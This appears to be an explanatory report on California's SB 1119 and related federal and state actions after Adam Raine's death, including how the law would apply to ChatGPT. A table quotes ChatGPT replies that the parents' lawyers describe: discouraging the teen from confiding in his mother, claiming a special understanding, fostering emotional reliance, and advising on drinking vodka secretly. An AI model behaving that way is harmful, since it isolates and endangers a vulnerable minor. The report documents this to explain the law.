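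In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot proposals into one measure on children's AI safety (Common Sense Media, 2026). Maria Raine went to Sacramento that April to support SB 1119 and its companion bill, AB 2023. She told reporters that ChatGPT knew her son was suicidal and had a plan, and "no alarm bells went off" (Wolffe, *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*). She also testified at a legislative hearing and travelled to Albany to support bills in New York, which she said passed unanimously (Darrow, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son’s death*).

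SB 1119 passed on 31 August 2026, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* quotes the Raines calling it "a serious and much needed step forward". OpenAI endorsed the bill the same day. Lawmakers had by then removed families' right to seek punitive damages under the bill and a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk to minors. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that an amendment three days before the vote further narrowed when families could sue. Altman reportedly tried to reach Newsom beforehand, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke that week. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the amendment.

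### Adam's chats under Adam's Law

The law probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. The definition quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. There are exemptions, but in its letter to Newsom, OpenAI discusses the bill as one that would apply to ChatGPT.

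The law's list of outputs that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent reads in places like a response to the complaint.

| What companies must try to prevent | Reply to Adam that the parents' lawyers quote or describe |
| --- | --- |
| Discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns with an appropriate adult | It was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother |
| Claiming to understand the child through a special relationship | His brother knew only the side Adam showed him, while ChatGPT had seen everything |
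| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | The chat should be the first place where someone saw him |
| Claiming to be capable of emotion | It was heartbreaking to be the only one who knew |
| Encouraging a child to drink alcohol | Advice on taking vodka without waking his parents |

A single reply of this kind would not automatically break the law, since a company could show that it had taken reasonable measures and the model failed anyway. For children under 16, the law by default stops a chatbot from carrying earlier conversations into new ones. For those aged 16 and 17, Adam's age group, a company may leave memory on if it has effective controls against reviving risky subjects. OpenAI argues that memory helps it recognise worrying patterns, and the failure to connect Adam's chats about alcohol and suicide supports that argument. His parents' lawyers see memory as a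 way to keep him attached.

None of this applies to conversations from 2025, so the Raines can't sue under the law named after their son. The law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, and sets no delayed date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 will, those duties would end six months before their replacements begin.

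### Congress and the regulators

Federal lawmakers have also proposed rules. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify ages and would ban AI companions for minors. It would have required OpenAI to establish that Adam was 16, though the company could have argued that the ban didn't cover ChatGPT because it was a homework assistant, not a companion. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, would let people sue the makers of AI systems in federal court. It would also treat those systems as products, so families like the Raines would not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a service. Neither bill had become law by the end of August 2026, when O'Leary wrote of "the absence of federal action". On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) still called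 for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments.

Regulators have used the powers they already have. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and questioned OpenAI, among other companies. Torney (2025) cited the inquiry in his testimony at the same Senate hearing as Matthew Raine. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits. They mainly accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A state that proves this would not have to show that ChatGPT caused any one death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.
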